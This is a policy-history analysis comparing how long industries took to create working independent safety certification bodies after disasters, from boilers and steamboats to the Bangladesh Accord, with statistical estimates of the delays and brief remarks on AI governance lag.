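On 3 July 2017 a boiler exploded at the Multifabs garment factory and killed at least 13 people. The Accord's engineers had inspected the factory, which had finished almost all its repairs. But the Accord did not cover boilers, which the government was supposed to monitor, according to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*. Maquila Solidarity Network's *Factory boiler explosion shows need to expand Accord inspections* (2017) called for the Accord to add them.

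The programme now covers about 4,000 boilers, but inspectors had confirmed repairs to only 13% of the boiler faults by June 2026. Routine return visits for boilers had begun just a year earlier.

By then the Accord no longer ran the inspections. In June 2020 it had handed them to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body that brands, unions and factory owners run together. Owners had no seats on the Accord's steering committee, so the handover gave the inspected firms a share of control over the inspector. The council still passes the ownership test because no single factory runs it, but the owners share an interest in cheaper repairs and later deadlines.

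The repair figures give no sign that the inspections collapsed after the handover, but they cannot show whether inspectors became more lenient, because a lenient inspector would confirm more repairs. The brands remain bound by contract. They signed new agreements with the unions in 2021 and 2023. As of September 2026, International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists 300 signatories to the wider agreement, which also covers Pakistan.

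The programme covers only factories that supply these brands. IndustriALL reported that a fire in Dhaka in October 2025 killed 16 people at premises the programme did not cover. Explosions also remain a danger. *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh* (Singsit, 2026) describes one in September 2026 that began with a gas cylinder.

### The delays in Bangladesh

| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
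|---|---|---|---|
| First-harm delay | Spectrum, 11 April 2005, or earlier | Accord signed, 23 May 2013 | At least 8 years 1 month |
| Trigger delay | Rana Plaza, 24 April 2013 | Accord signed, 23 May 2013 | 29 days |
| Building time | Accord signed, 23 May 2013 | First 1,100 factories inspected, September 2014 | About 16 months |

The first-harm delay starts with Spectrum because, like Rana Plaza, it was a building collapse. The Accord also covered fire, and accounts of deadly fires in Bangladeshi garment factories usually begin in 1990. Counting from then would make the delay more than 22 years.

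The working date depends on whether coverage is measured by workers or by factories. The Accord protected about two million workers, roughly half the usual estimate for the industry. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, founded in July 2013 by Walmart and other mostly North American retailers, covered more than 700 factories, some of which also supplied Accord brands. Together the two schemes probably reached most workers by late 2014, but they may never have covered half of all factories, because many small ones supplied neither group.

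The social auditors were also outside checkers, and BSCI had been sending them into factories since before Spectrum collapsed. If BSCI's launch in 2003 counts as the founding, there was no delay after Spectrum, but the building time grows to about 11 years because the auditors' standard did not cover whether a building was structurally safe.

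## How long the delays were across all the cases

The shortest trigger delay in the six fields is the Bangladesh Accord's 29 days, and the longest is the about 17 years between Bhopal and outside certification of American chemical plants. Five more bodies, in shipping, aviation, company auditing and salad greens, help show which end of that range is more typical.

### Five more bodies

- Ships, 1828. Storms in the winter of 1821 wrecked about 2,000 ships across Europe, killed 20,000 people and bankrupted most marine insurers, according to Bureau Veritas's *Our history*. In June 1828 two underwriters and a broker opened an office in Antwerp to tell insurers how far they could trust each ship. The office became the inspection company Bureau Veritas, which dates its early classification of ships to 1832.
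- Aircraft, 1926. The Air Commerce Act of 20 May 1926 told the US Commerce Department to license pilots and certify aircraft. No single crash led to it. FAA's *Brief History* credits industry leaders, who thought commercial flying needed federal safety standards to grow.
- Aircraft again, 1958. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. On 23 August 1958 the president signed the law that created the independent agency now called the FAA, and it opened on 31 December.
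- Company auditors, 2002. The accountants who audit US public companies regulated themselves until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board on 30 July 2002, eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. The SEC Historical Society traces the failures behind this law back to the collapse of Westec, an oil and mining company, in 1965.
- Leafy greens, 2007. In mid-September 2006 the FDA warned the public about *E. coli* in Californian spinach. Agricultural Marketing Service's *Proposed National Marketing Agreement Regulating Leafy Green Vegetables* (2011) records that the state's industry responded with a safety agreement, which took effect on 10 February 2007. According to DayMark Safety (2007), state inspectors began formal audits on 23 July, and the agreement's members could face fines or expulsion.

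Storms and false accounts are not failures of a technology, so the ships and the auditors are looser matches than the rest.

### The full table

A plus sign marks a minimum. "Body came first" means that an outside checker existed before the first serious harm.

| Body | First serious harm | Trigger disaster | Founding date | Working date | First-harm delay | Trigger delay | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
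| Ship classification, Antwerp | Unknown | Winter 1821 | June 1828 | 1832 | Unknown | 6 to 7 years | About 4 years |
| US steamboats | June 1816 | April 1838 | July 1838 | March 1853 | 22 years | 73 days | 14 years 8 months |
| British factory boilers | 1800–09 | 1851 | January 1855 | 1901 | 45 to 55 years | About 4 years | 46 years |
| Baden boilers | By January 1855 | January 1865 | January 1866 | March 1874 | 10 years 11 months+ | 343 days | 8 years 2 months |
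| US factory boilers | June 1816 | April 1865 | June 1866 | 1907 | 50 years | 14 months | 41 years |
| US electrical equipment | 1881 | None | March 1894 | About 1914 | 13 years | None | 20 years |
| US vaccines and antitoxins | By October 1901 | October 1901 | July 1902 | August 1903 | 8 months+ | 8 months | 14 months |
| US civil aviation | After 1903 | None | May 1926 | Unknown | Under 23 years | None | Unknown |
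| US new drugs | By October 1901 | October 1937 | June 1938 | June 1938 | 36 years 8 months+ | 257 days | Close to zero |
| US aviation agency of 1958 | As for 1926 | June 1956 | August 1958 | December 1958 | Not counted | 26 months | 4 months |
| US nuclear plants | March 1979 | March 1979 | December 1979 | January 1988 | 8 to 9 months | 8 to 9 months | 8 years |
| US government computer testing | November 1988 | None | 1981 | Never | Body came first | None | 33 years+ |
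| Canadian chemical plants | By 1921 | December 1984 | 1994 | None clear | 72 years+ | About 10 years | 32 years+ |
| Audits of certificate authorities | August 2011 | None | August 2000 | July 2012 | Body came first | None | 11 years 10 months |
| US chemical plants | By 1921 | December 1984 | 2002 | None clear | 80 years+ | About 17 years | 24 years+ |
| US company auditors | 1965 | December 2001 | July 2002 | 2004 | 37 years | 8 months | About 2 years |
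| Payment cards | By January 2000 | None | September 2006 | None clear | 6 years 8 months+ | None | 20 years+ |
| California leafy greens | 1995 | September 2006 | February 2007 | July 2007 | 11 to 12 years | 5 months | 5 months |
| Bangladesh garment factories | By April 2005 | April 2013 | May 2013 | September 2014 | 8 years 1 month+ | 29 days | 16 months |
| Public certificate logs | August 2011 | August 2011 | January 2015 | April 2018 | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 4 months |

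Several of the new dates are debatable. Baden's first-harm delay starts with an explosion elsewhere in Germany, at a wagon factory in Hanover on 27 January 1855. The explosion killed seven workers, according to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*. The number of ships Bureau Veritas covered in 1832 is unknown, so its working date is a guess.

The board overseeing auditors could be counted as working from October 2003. By then it had registered 598 firms, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. That was most of the roughly 700 that the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog’s List* reported at the start of that year. But the board had planned to look at only 16 audits in 2003, and full inspections began in 2004.

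The working date for leafy greens could be set later, because growers and handlers were still joining the agreement when the audits began. Henshaw (2007), in *They ensure growers, handlers meet standards*, reported that the board had just reopened sign-ups for the rest of the year. By the autumn of 2009, the agreement covered 99% of California's production.

### How typical is a quick response?

The full table supports about half of a simple summary of the six fields, which is that certifiers appear decades after the first deaths but within weeks or months of a trigger disaster.

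| Delay | Bodies with a figure | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-harm delay | 15 | 8 months | 13 years | 80 years or more |
| Trigger delay | 15 | 29 days | 343 days | About 17 years |

Of the 15 first-harm delays, seven were longer than 20 years and five were shorter than ten. The median is a minimum because several of the shorter delays are measured from the earliest recorded harm, and the real first harm may have come sooner. The count excludes government computer testing and audits of certificate authorities because they existed before the harm. Counting their delays as zero would lower the median to about 12 years.

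Eight of the 15 trigger delays were shorter than a year, and the Hartford boiler insurer's was 14 months. The other six ranged from about two to 17 years. "Weeks to about a year" therefore describes the delay for a little over half of the bodies that had a trigger disaster. Five other bodies had no trigger disaster.

The two delays can be compared for 13 of the bodies. For ten of these, at least eight years passed between the first serious harm and the trigger disaster, which was longer than the wait from the trigger disaster to the body's founding.

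### Why trigger delays look short

Britain had 483 recorded boiler explosions in the 1860s, by Bartrip's figures, an average of one every 7.6 days. If the explosions came at random and Parliament had passed an inspection law on a random day in that decade, the most recent explosion would have happened 7.6 days earlier on average. (The average is the full 7.6 days rather than half because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap between explosions than in a short one.) A historian could then have written that Parliament acted about a week after an explosion, although the explosion had not prompted the law. Parliament actually passed no inspection law in the 1860s, even after an explosion killed 29 people in 1862.

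American steamboats had about 230 explosions in three decades, or roughly one every seven weeks. The 1838 Act came ten weeks after the *Moselle*, so the length of that delay is weak evidence of whether the *Moselle* caused the Act. The delay also depends on which disaster a historian picks as the trigger. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, lists three that spring and summer: the *Oronoko* on 21 April (77 days before the Act), the *Moselle* on 25 April (73 days) and the *Pulaski* on 18 June (19 days). Picking one would be harder still for the second Act, in 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, counts seven explosions in the preceding eight months, with more than 700 deaths.

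The delays in the newer cases also depend on which event we count from. FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* mentions two more midair collisions in the spring of 1958, and counting from those cuts the aviation delay from 26 months to a few months. The telephone company WorldCom admitted its accounting fraud in June 2002, so the auditors' delay is eight months counting from Enron but about five weeks counting from WorldCom.

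The historian Oliver MacDonagh proposed that Victorian governments stepped in when a situation became "intolerable". According to Bartrip, Jenifer Hart objected that nobody can test this, because any conditions that didn't lead to reform were by definition tolerated. The same objection of circularity applies to trigger disasters.

One partial remedy is to compare the trigger delay with the usual gap between similar disasters. In a letter to growers ten months before the spinach outbreak, the FDA (2005) counted 19 *E. coli* outbreaks from lettuce and spinach since 1995, or about one every seven months. They had made about 409 people ill and killed two. The Californian agreement came five months after the public warning, so the timing alone could be a coincidence. The evidence that the outbreak mattered is that the industry set up the agreement in response to it.

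Rana Plaza passes this test easily, because brands signed the Bangladesh Accord 29 days after the collapse, and the last comparable collapse in the record, Spectrum, had happened eight years earlier. The hindsight problem is therefore worst for boilers and salad, where harm was frequent, and small for rare disasters.

The table also omits disasters that nobody calls a trigger for an inspection association, such as the 1855 explosion in Hanover, which killed seven people. According to Meile der Innovationen, Hanover did not get an inspection association until 1873, 18 years later, while Mannheim had one within a year of an 1865 explosion that killed one person.

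### Bodies that do not work yet

Fifteen bodies have both a founding date and a working date, and their median building time is about four years. This figure is too low because it leaves out four bodies that have gone 20 years or more without clearly passing the three tests.

Statisticians call such an unfinished wait censored. We know that it has lasted at least 20 years, say, but not how long it will last in the end. Treating these cases as if they had finished today would also make the typical wait look too short. The usual solution is a method named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, which estimates the share of bodies still not working t years after their founding:

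S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over every time tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of bodies that began working at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still waiting just before then. A body with an unfinished wait counts in nᵢ only for as long as it has waited so far, and it never counts in dᵢ.

| Years after founding | Still waiting | Began working | Share still not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 19 | 8 | 11/19 = 58% |
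| About 8 | 11 | 2 | 58% × 9/11 = 47% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 47% × 8/9 = 42% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 42% × 7/8 = 37% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 37% × 6/7 = 32% |
| 41 | 2 | 1 | 32% × 1/2 = 16% |
| 46 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The first row combines eight bodies. This gives the same result as calculating eight separate steps because no unfinished cases dropped out in those years. The four unfinished cases drop out between year 20 and year 41, and the number still waiting falls from six to two.

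The share of cases still without a working body falls below 50% at about eight years, so the median building time is twice the median for the finished cases alone. The end of the table is much less reliable, because the fall from 32% to zero depends entirely on factory boilers in Britain and the United States.

The method also assumes that an unfinished case could still succeed. That assumption is too optimistic for government computer testing, whose successor stopped broad evaluations of operating systems in 2014. The chemical schemes may be unfinished because they were built without serious penalties, in which case more time will not help them.

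Frontier AI also still has no independent certification body. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

### Cases that copied one another

Some rows in the table are not independent evidence of how long societies take to set up a certification body, though calculating a median treats them as if they were. According to TÜV Nord, the boiler owners and shipping companies who set up Germany's second association, in Hamburg in 1869, followed the English model, as Mannheim's founders had. If each of Germany's twenty or so early associations had its own row, half the table would record the spread of one idea from Manchester.

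For that reason the table has no row for Hamburg, or for Arizona, which adopted its own leafy-greens agreement eight months after California's. Five of the rows it does have still overlap with others:

- Baden's association copied Manchester's.
- The delay for US factory boilers starts from a steamboat explosion that has already started another row.
- The new-drug law came from the same government as the vaccine law, and its delay starts from the same deaths.
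- The American chemical programme followed Canada's.
- The aviation agency of 1958 took over the work of an older body.

Without those five, the median first-harm delay is about 12 years, the median trigger delay is about eight months, and the median building time is still about eight years. The medians hardly change, but each is now based on 10 to 14 bodies.

Even some of the bodies in the remaining rows had earlier models. *Bureau Veritas SA*, an encyclopedia entry on the company, says the forerunner of Lloyd's Register in Britain had been publishing a list of ships since the mid-18th century. The American auditors' board is a clearer example of a body that had no model. According to the SEC Historical Society, its first members and staff built it "without models or prototypes".

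### The Governance Lag Index

An earlier attempt to put numbers on delays of this kind comes from Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*. The Governance Lag Index starts when researchers first document a way in which AI can fail, and adds up three intervals:

lag = (first guideline − documentation) + (law − first guideline) + (enforcement − law)

When the three parts of the delay are added together, the intermediate dates cancel out, so the total is the time from documentation to enforcement. The parts are useful only if they are shown separately.

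Wedd argues that AI is slower than other industries. Wedd's main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that an AI system reads. Researchers documented it in September 2022, and more than 40 months later no country was enforcing a law that specifically required developers to guard against it. For comparison, Wedd gives 4.5 months for the Boeing 737 MAX, 4 months for Three Mile Island, about 7 years for the painkiller Vioxx and 82 months for banking after the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

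The two short figures, for the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island, are hard to compare with AI's 40 months. The 737 MAX figure ends when regulators grounded the aircraft. The FAA was then 60 years old, so the figure shows how fast an existing agency used its powers, whereas the AI figure includes the time needed to create the powers. The Three Mile Island figure ends with a reactor shutdown in July 1979, five months before the industry founded INPO and more than eight years before INPO had much influence. The Vioxx and Lehman figures are fairer comparisons because they end with a new law and a new rule, and both are longer than the AI figure.

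The nuclear figure of 4 months also does not follow the formula, because it starts from the accident. Wedd dates the documentation to the Kemeny report of October 1979, three months after the shutdown, so the formula would give a negative lag.

The index's own data set contains ten AI failure modes, according to a shorter brief from Failure-First, the project that published Wedd's paper. The longest confirmed lag is 3,362 days, from the 2013 finding that small changes to an image can fool image-recognition software to a US guideline on such attacks. Some failure modes have no end date yet. Two others have negative lags because a general guideline existed before researchers described the specific attack. As the brief points out, this does not mean the guideline gave any protection.

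At least one entry in the brief looks wrong. It gives 1,421 days from the discovery of prompt injection to the first guideline. Counted from September 2022, that period would end in about July 2026, but the brief describes the position in March 2026. The brief also states that ten events are too few for conclusions about averages and that at least 30 are needed. The 20 bodies compared here are also too few by that standard.

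### The base rate

The estimated median first-harm delay is 13 years, with an interval of 7 to 50 years. That interval runs from the fourth-shortest to the fourth-longest of the 15 delays, and if they were a random sample, it would contain the true median about 96% of the time. By the same method, the estimated median trigger delay is 11 months, with an interval of 8 months to 4 years, and the estimated median building time is eight years, with an interval of about one year to more than 20.

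These ranges are too narrow because the sample was not random, some certifiers copied others, and industries that never got a certifier are missing.

The median time from the first serious harm to a working body is about 37 years, estimated with the Kaplan-Meier method from the 15 bodies with a first-harm delay. That is more than the sum of the two medians, 13 and 8 years, partly because some of the industries that were slow to found a body were also slow to make it work. Individual cases vary widely. The US vaccine law was working less than two years after the deaths in St. Louis, while a working body for British factory boilers took more than 90 years.

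The trigger delay is the least useful of these figures for prediction because it applies only to disasters that lead to a new body, and nobody can know on the day of a disaster whether it will. In the leafy greens case, the outbreak that led to a new body was at least the twentieth.

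## What shortened the delay

Seven conditions might explain why clothing brands founded the Bangladesh Accord within a month of the Rana Plaza building collapse, while American chemical companies took about 17 years after the Bhopal gas leak to accept outside certification.

- Known cause: experts agreed on what caused the harm, and an inspector had a way to test for it.
- Ready model: a standard, a bill or a foreign scheme was available to copy.
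- Loss-bearer: someone other than the firm at fault, such as an insurer, paid for the damage and could act to prevent more.
- Gatekeeper: a private party could shut unchecked products out of the market.
- Few firms: there were few firms to check, and an accident at one hurt the reputation of all.
- Traceable harm: people could easily see which product had done the damage.
- State threat: the government seemed likely to step in if the industry did nothing.

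The table shows which conditions were present in 12 cases on the day of the trigger disaster, or on the founding date if there was no trigger. "No" includes cases whose histories give no sign of the condition. A dash means the state founded the body. The table leaves out bodies that existed before the first serious harm, the five bodies in shipping, aviation, auditing and salad greens, and Canada's chemical scheme, which was much like the American one.

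| Case | Trigger delay | Known cause | Ready model | Loss-bearer | Gatekeeper | Few firms | Traceable harm | State threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh factories | 29 days | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| US steamboats | 73 days | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | – |
| US vaccines | 8 months | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| US new drugs | 257 days | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | – |
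| US nuclear plants | 8 to 9 months | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baden boilers | 343 days | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US factory boilers | 14 months | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Certificate logs | 3 years 4 months | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| British factory boilers | About 4 years | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US chemical plants | About 17 years | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
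| US electrical equipment | No trigger | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Payment cards | No trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of these answers are debatable. The boiler insurers in Hartford and Mannheim are marked "No" under loss-bearer because they took on the losses only after they were founded. Vaccine makers count as few, although their exact number in 1901 is uncertain.

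### Having a draft ready

Of the ten cases with a trigger disaster, six had a model ready to copy. Their median trigger delay was about eight months, compared with about three years and eight months for the other four.

Bangladesh is the best example of how an existing draft shortened the delay. According to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, unions and campaigners had published their main demands, including expert inspections and public reports, in April 2010. Most brands refused to sign the agreement that grew out of these demands, and even after Rana Plaza collapsed they could not agree with the unions on its key principles. But because the text already existed, the unions could reissue it with small changes 11 days after the collapse, and the brands signed that version.

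Pakistan is the best counterexample. The Bangladesh Accord was available to copy from May 2013, eight months after the deadly fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, and some of its signatories also bought clothes from Pakistan. But Clean Clothes Campaign's *Solidarity statement on the anniversary of the Ali Enterprises fire* dates the Pakistan Accord to December 2022, ten years after the fire.

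Having a model already written shortens the delay after the triggering disaster more than it shortens the whole wait, because writing the model takes time too. The steamboat Act of 1838 came 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded, but it followed 14 years of failed bills.

Knowing the cause also seems to shorten the delay, as it did at Rana Plaza, where the cracks were visible. The steamboat explosions are evidence against this, because the Franklin Institute had explained them by 1837 but Congress did not require a pressure test until 1852.

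A body can also be founded before anyone knows how to do its job. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the nuclear industry's institute, INPO, as a possible model for oil companies, found that INPO did not set up its own inspection process until a few years after its founding. It first had to study what needed inspecting. A usable test may therefore do more to shorten the time a new body needs to start inspecting than to speed its founding.

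### Who was losing money

In the four cases with a loss-bearer, the median first-harm delay was about 5 years, compared with about 29 years in the other eight. Counting the Hartford and Mannheim insurers as loss-bearers too raises the first median to about 9 years and leaves the second at about 29. An insurer can act on a run of small losses, while a legislature usually needs a widely reported event. The clearest example is the fire insurers who wrote wiring rules in 1881, within months of the mill fires.

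But three of the four cases with a loss-bearer date from after 1978, and industries may have become quicker to respond for other reasons. The vaccine law shows that a loss-bearer is not essential, since Congress passed it eight months after the deaths in St. Louis with no insurer involved. Insurers also do not always want stricter checks. In 1869 the directors of a British boiler insurer lobbied against compulsory inspection, which would have brought government inspectors into their business.

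Harm was easy to trace in 11 of the 12 cases, so the table gives little evidence on whether traceability shortened the delay. The 1937 elixir is the best evidence that it did, because patients died soon after taking it and inspectors could find the bottles. Payment cards are the exception, since a stolen card number does not reveal which shop lost it, but the card networks still wrote a standard. The lack of other exceptions probably reflects how the cases were chosen, since industries whose harm is hard to trace may never get a certifier and so would not appear in a list of certifiers.

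### Rivals with a shared reputation

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how much an accident at one American chemical company hurt the others. The damage to rivals grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry set up its own programme. They also cite earlier research showing that Three Mile Island lowered electricity companies' share prices in general. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

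The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best example of rivals who had a reason to police one another and did so. In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, lists other advantages the industry had. The companies used almost identical technology, competed little because each served its own region, and had few trade secrets to protect. They also had a strong leader in W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and they made INPO membership compulsory.

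The accident may have caused some of this unity. Rees found that officials remembered each company in the earlier industry as an "independent barony". In 1978, an outsider might not have considered nuclear power the industry most likely to police itself.

Bangladesh is the best evidence that independent certification can appear quickly even in an industry with many firms. It had thousands of garment factories, but a few dozen foreign buyers could decide for many of them.

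An organisation can move quickly when it needs nobody else's agreement. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up a certification programme for its submarines within 54 days. The programme fails the ownership test because the Navy was checking its own boats, although it kept the safety inspectors separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

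### Acting to keep the government out

INPO is also the best evidence for the idea that a threat of government action shortens the delay. In 1979, a presidential commission was investigating the industry, and the federal regulator could close any plant.

The threat of government inspection may lead an industry to found a certification body sooner but take longer to make it effective. Such a threat helped produce the Manchester boiler association in 1855, but the association covered less than a fifth of boilers and could not force owners to repair them. Fairbairn wanted to remove any excuse for government inspection, and he probably succeeded, since Parliament did not require regular examinations of factory boilers until 1901. An industry that wants to keep inspectors out only needs a body that looks good enough to legislators.

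The Baden government carried out the threat by making boiler inspection compulsory eight years after the Mannheim society was founded. It let the society do many of the inspections.

### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a general account of policy change in 1984. He described three "streams" that run separately most of the time:

1. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they must deal with, often because of a disaster.
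2. In the policy stream, experts and campaigners develop solutions, sometimes for years before anyone wants them.
3. In the politics stream, the public mood, interest groups and the people in power change.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as a brief opportunity to bring the streams together. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who do this. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon built on a 1972 theory in which problems and solutions exist independently and combine unpredictably.

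The 1938 drug law fits Kingdon's account well. The bill had been in Congress since 1933, the elixir created an urgent problem in October 1937, and settling the dispute over advertising in March 1938 removed a political obstacle. In Kingdon's account, having a draft ready helps so much because a policy window may close before anyone can write one.

Kingdon's multiple streams model explains less about private bodies. Chicago's fire insurers paid for a testing laboratory in 1894 without waiting for the public mood to change. The politics stream is also hard to judge in advance. Conditions looked favourable once the brands had signed the Bangladesh Accord, but the same brands had refused to sign the same draft five months earlier, after the Tazreen fire. Hart's objection to MacDonagh's "intolerable" conditions also applies, because a theory cannot predict reform if its conditions can be identified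 only afterwards.

The Option Space, a newsletter on the politics of AI, used Kingdon's framework to compare Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the thinning of the ozone layer. The comparison was about when disasters lead to international treaties, not certification bodies. Scientists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, but chemical companies lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. Other scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on a treaty in 1987. By then, a UN agency had done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell. Like many certifiers, the treaty came long after the first warning but soon after the event that made the news.

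Three Mile Island led to no treaty because the damage stayed in one country and that country's government could deal with it. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, scientists could trace it to one reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was already there to draft the two treaties that followed. *The Option Space* argues that a new forum would probably have taken years, noting that countries spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

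According to the newsletter, ready institutions and a clear cause mattered most when combined with shared harm, willing governments and available solutions, though these conditions overlap. It covers cases that people already discuss as precedents for AI, a selection that favours famous successes.

### What ended the building time

The US steamboat and new-drug cases have the same answers in every column of the table, and both bodies began within nine months of a disaster. The seven conditions therefore cannot explain why steamboat inspection took almost 15 years to start working while drug approval worked almost at once.

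An existing institution can probably shorten the delay. The Food and Drug Administration already had chemists and inspectors in 1938, while the steamboat law relied on inspectors appointed by local judges, who had no test to apply. Two bodies not in the table also started quickly with existing staff. The aviation agency of 1958 took over an older body's work and opened within four months, and California's leafy-greens programme used state inspectors and began audits within five months.

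The delay otherwise ended when someone could make a check hard to avoid. The state did this for boilers in Britain, Baden and Massachusetts, while gatekeepers mainly did it for electrical goods, certificate logs and Bangladeshi factories. INPO needed both. Its insurer began asking for inspection reports in 1984, but the worst plant improved only after the regulator had closed it.

This pattern is partly true by definition, since a body counts as working only when it covers most of its industry and failure has serious consequences. Among the gatekeepers, clothing brands took about 16 months to reach that point, Chrome took 3 years and 4 months, and the fire insurers took about 20 years. The brands and Chrome were faster because they could each make one rule for everyone they dealt with, while the insurers depended on local inspectors and had to work through one type of product at a time.

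Payment cards are the best evidence that a gatekeeper alone is not enough to shorten the delay. The card networks could cut off any shop, but they let most small shops assess themselves. Microsoft likewise required audits of certificate authorities soon after 2000, but the industry had no common rules for issuing ordinary certificates until 2012.

### Did worse disasters get faster responses?

A simpler explanation is that people act quickly when a disaster is bad enough, and some cases fit. Rana Plaza, which killed 1,134 people, had the shortest trigger delay, and the *Moselle*, which killed between 81 and 151, had the next shortest. But the bodies that followed four other disasters all took between eight months and a year, though the elixir killed 105 people, the St. Louis antitoxin 13, the Mannheim boiler one and Three Mile Island nobody.

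A higher death toll did not always shorten the delay. Bhopal killed thousands, more than any of the other disasters, yet had the longest trigger delay. Distance may partly explain this, since the victims were in India and the slow response was in the United States. The *Sultana* disaster killed more than 1,800 people 14 months before the Hartford company was founded, though it is doubtful that the disaster prompted the founding.

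Pairs of similar disasters are a better test because more of the background stays the same. Tazreen and Rana Plaza are the best pair for testing whether severity shortened the delay. They happened five months apart in the same industry and country, with the same draft agreement available, but the brands signed only after Rana Plaza, the deadlier of the two.

In other pairs, the country with less harm acted sooner. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that thalidomide harmed some 5,000 children in West Germany, and describes a government friendly to a large drug industry. In the United States, the drug reached only about 20,000 patients, all in trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Congress changed its law within a year, while West Germany took about 15 years.

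The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top rating on the international nuclear accident scale as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. One reason may be that treaties adopted after Chernobyl already covered warnings and assistance.

The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster is the most useful comparison with Three Mile Island, because a presidential commission recommended industry self-policing after both accidents. The oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in US waters. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended that oil companies create a body like INPO. Instead, the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, formed the Center for Offshore Safety with other trade groups. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on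 science, were still calling for an independent safety organisation that did no lobbying (*Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2016).

The oil accident was deadlier and did far more damage, so severity cannot explain why the nuclear companies went further. The commission had foreseen some of the obstacles for oil companies, which varied more in size and technology than nuclear companies, had secrets to protect from competitors, and feared antitrust claims if they worked together on safety.

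The US government moved faster on a rule that other countries had already tried. Soon after the Piper Alpha rig disaster of 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to show that they had a system for managing safety. The American Petroleum Institute resisted a similar rule for years. The US government did not announce one until September 2010, five months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, although the British model had been available for almost two decades.

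Publicity seems to explain the shorter delays better than the death toll does, but it doesn't fit every case either. WSR Network's *WSR Success Story Bangladesh Accord* (2017) credits an ABC News story with pushing PVH to sign the early agreement, and media and consumer pressure with bringing in other brands after Rana Plaza. The network promotes such agreements, so it has an interest in showing that campaigns work. Three Mile Island also got unusual attention, partly because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. But newspapers wrote little about the drug bill even after the elixir deaths, and Congress still passed it.

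The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied what follows earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his finding that greater damage and more news coverage go with more attention to the problem, but that the politics of each field can lead to very different results. In *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, Birkland later acknowledged that his original models covered the events but left out the state of policy and politics. This fits the pairs above, since a terrible disaster draws attention but the response depends on what is ready and who has the power to act.

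### What twelve cases can show about causes

The link between a ready model and a short trigger delay is the clearest pattern in the table. To check how easily chance could produce it, we can rank the ten cases with a trigger disaster from fastest to slowest and add up the ranks of the four that had no ready model. Of the 210 ways to choose four cases from the ten, between 4 and 12 give a total at least as high, depending on whether INPO was slightly faster or slightly slower than the two drug laws. If a ready model made no difference, a pattern this strong would turn up about 2 to 6% of the time.

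But seven conditions and three delays make 21 possible comparisons, so about one of them should look this strong by luck. Anyone filling in the table also knows how long each case took, which can influence their answers in doubtful cases. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine American auditing systems in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They found that public bodies did more of the checking where the possible harm was greater and fewer firms dominated the market, but said their study could not establish cause either.

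Barnett and King warn against the related mistake of assuming that people created an institution to do what it now does. INPO lets nuclear companies monitor one another, but that alone does not prove they founded it for that reason. Evidence from within a single case is often better. The Accord's text closely followed the earlier draft, which is direct evidence that the draft saved time, whatever happened in the other 11 cases.

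Several conditions also occur together so often that their effects can't be separated. A known cause and a ready model were both present or both absent in 10 of the 12 cases, probably because people rarely write a standard before they understand the problem. The same is true of loss-bearers and gatekeepers, since an insurer or card network is often both. All three state-founded bodies had a known cause and a ready model, so their speed might be due to either condition or to the power of the state.

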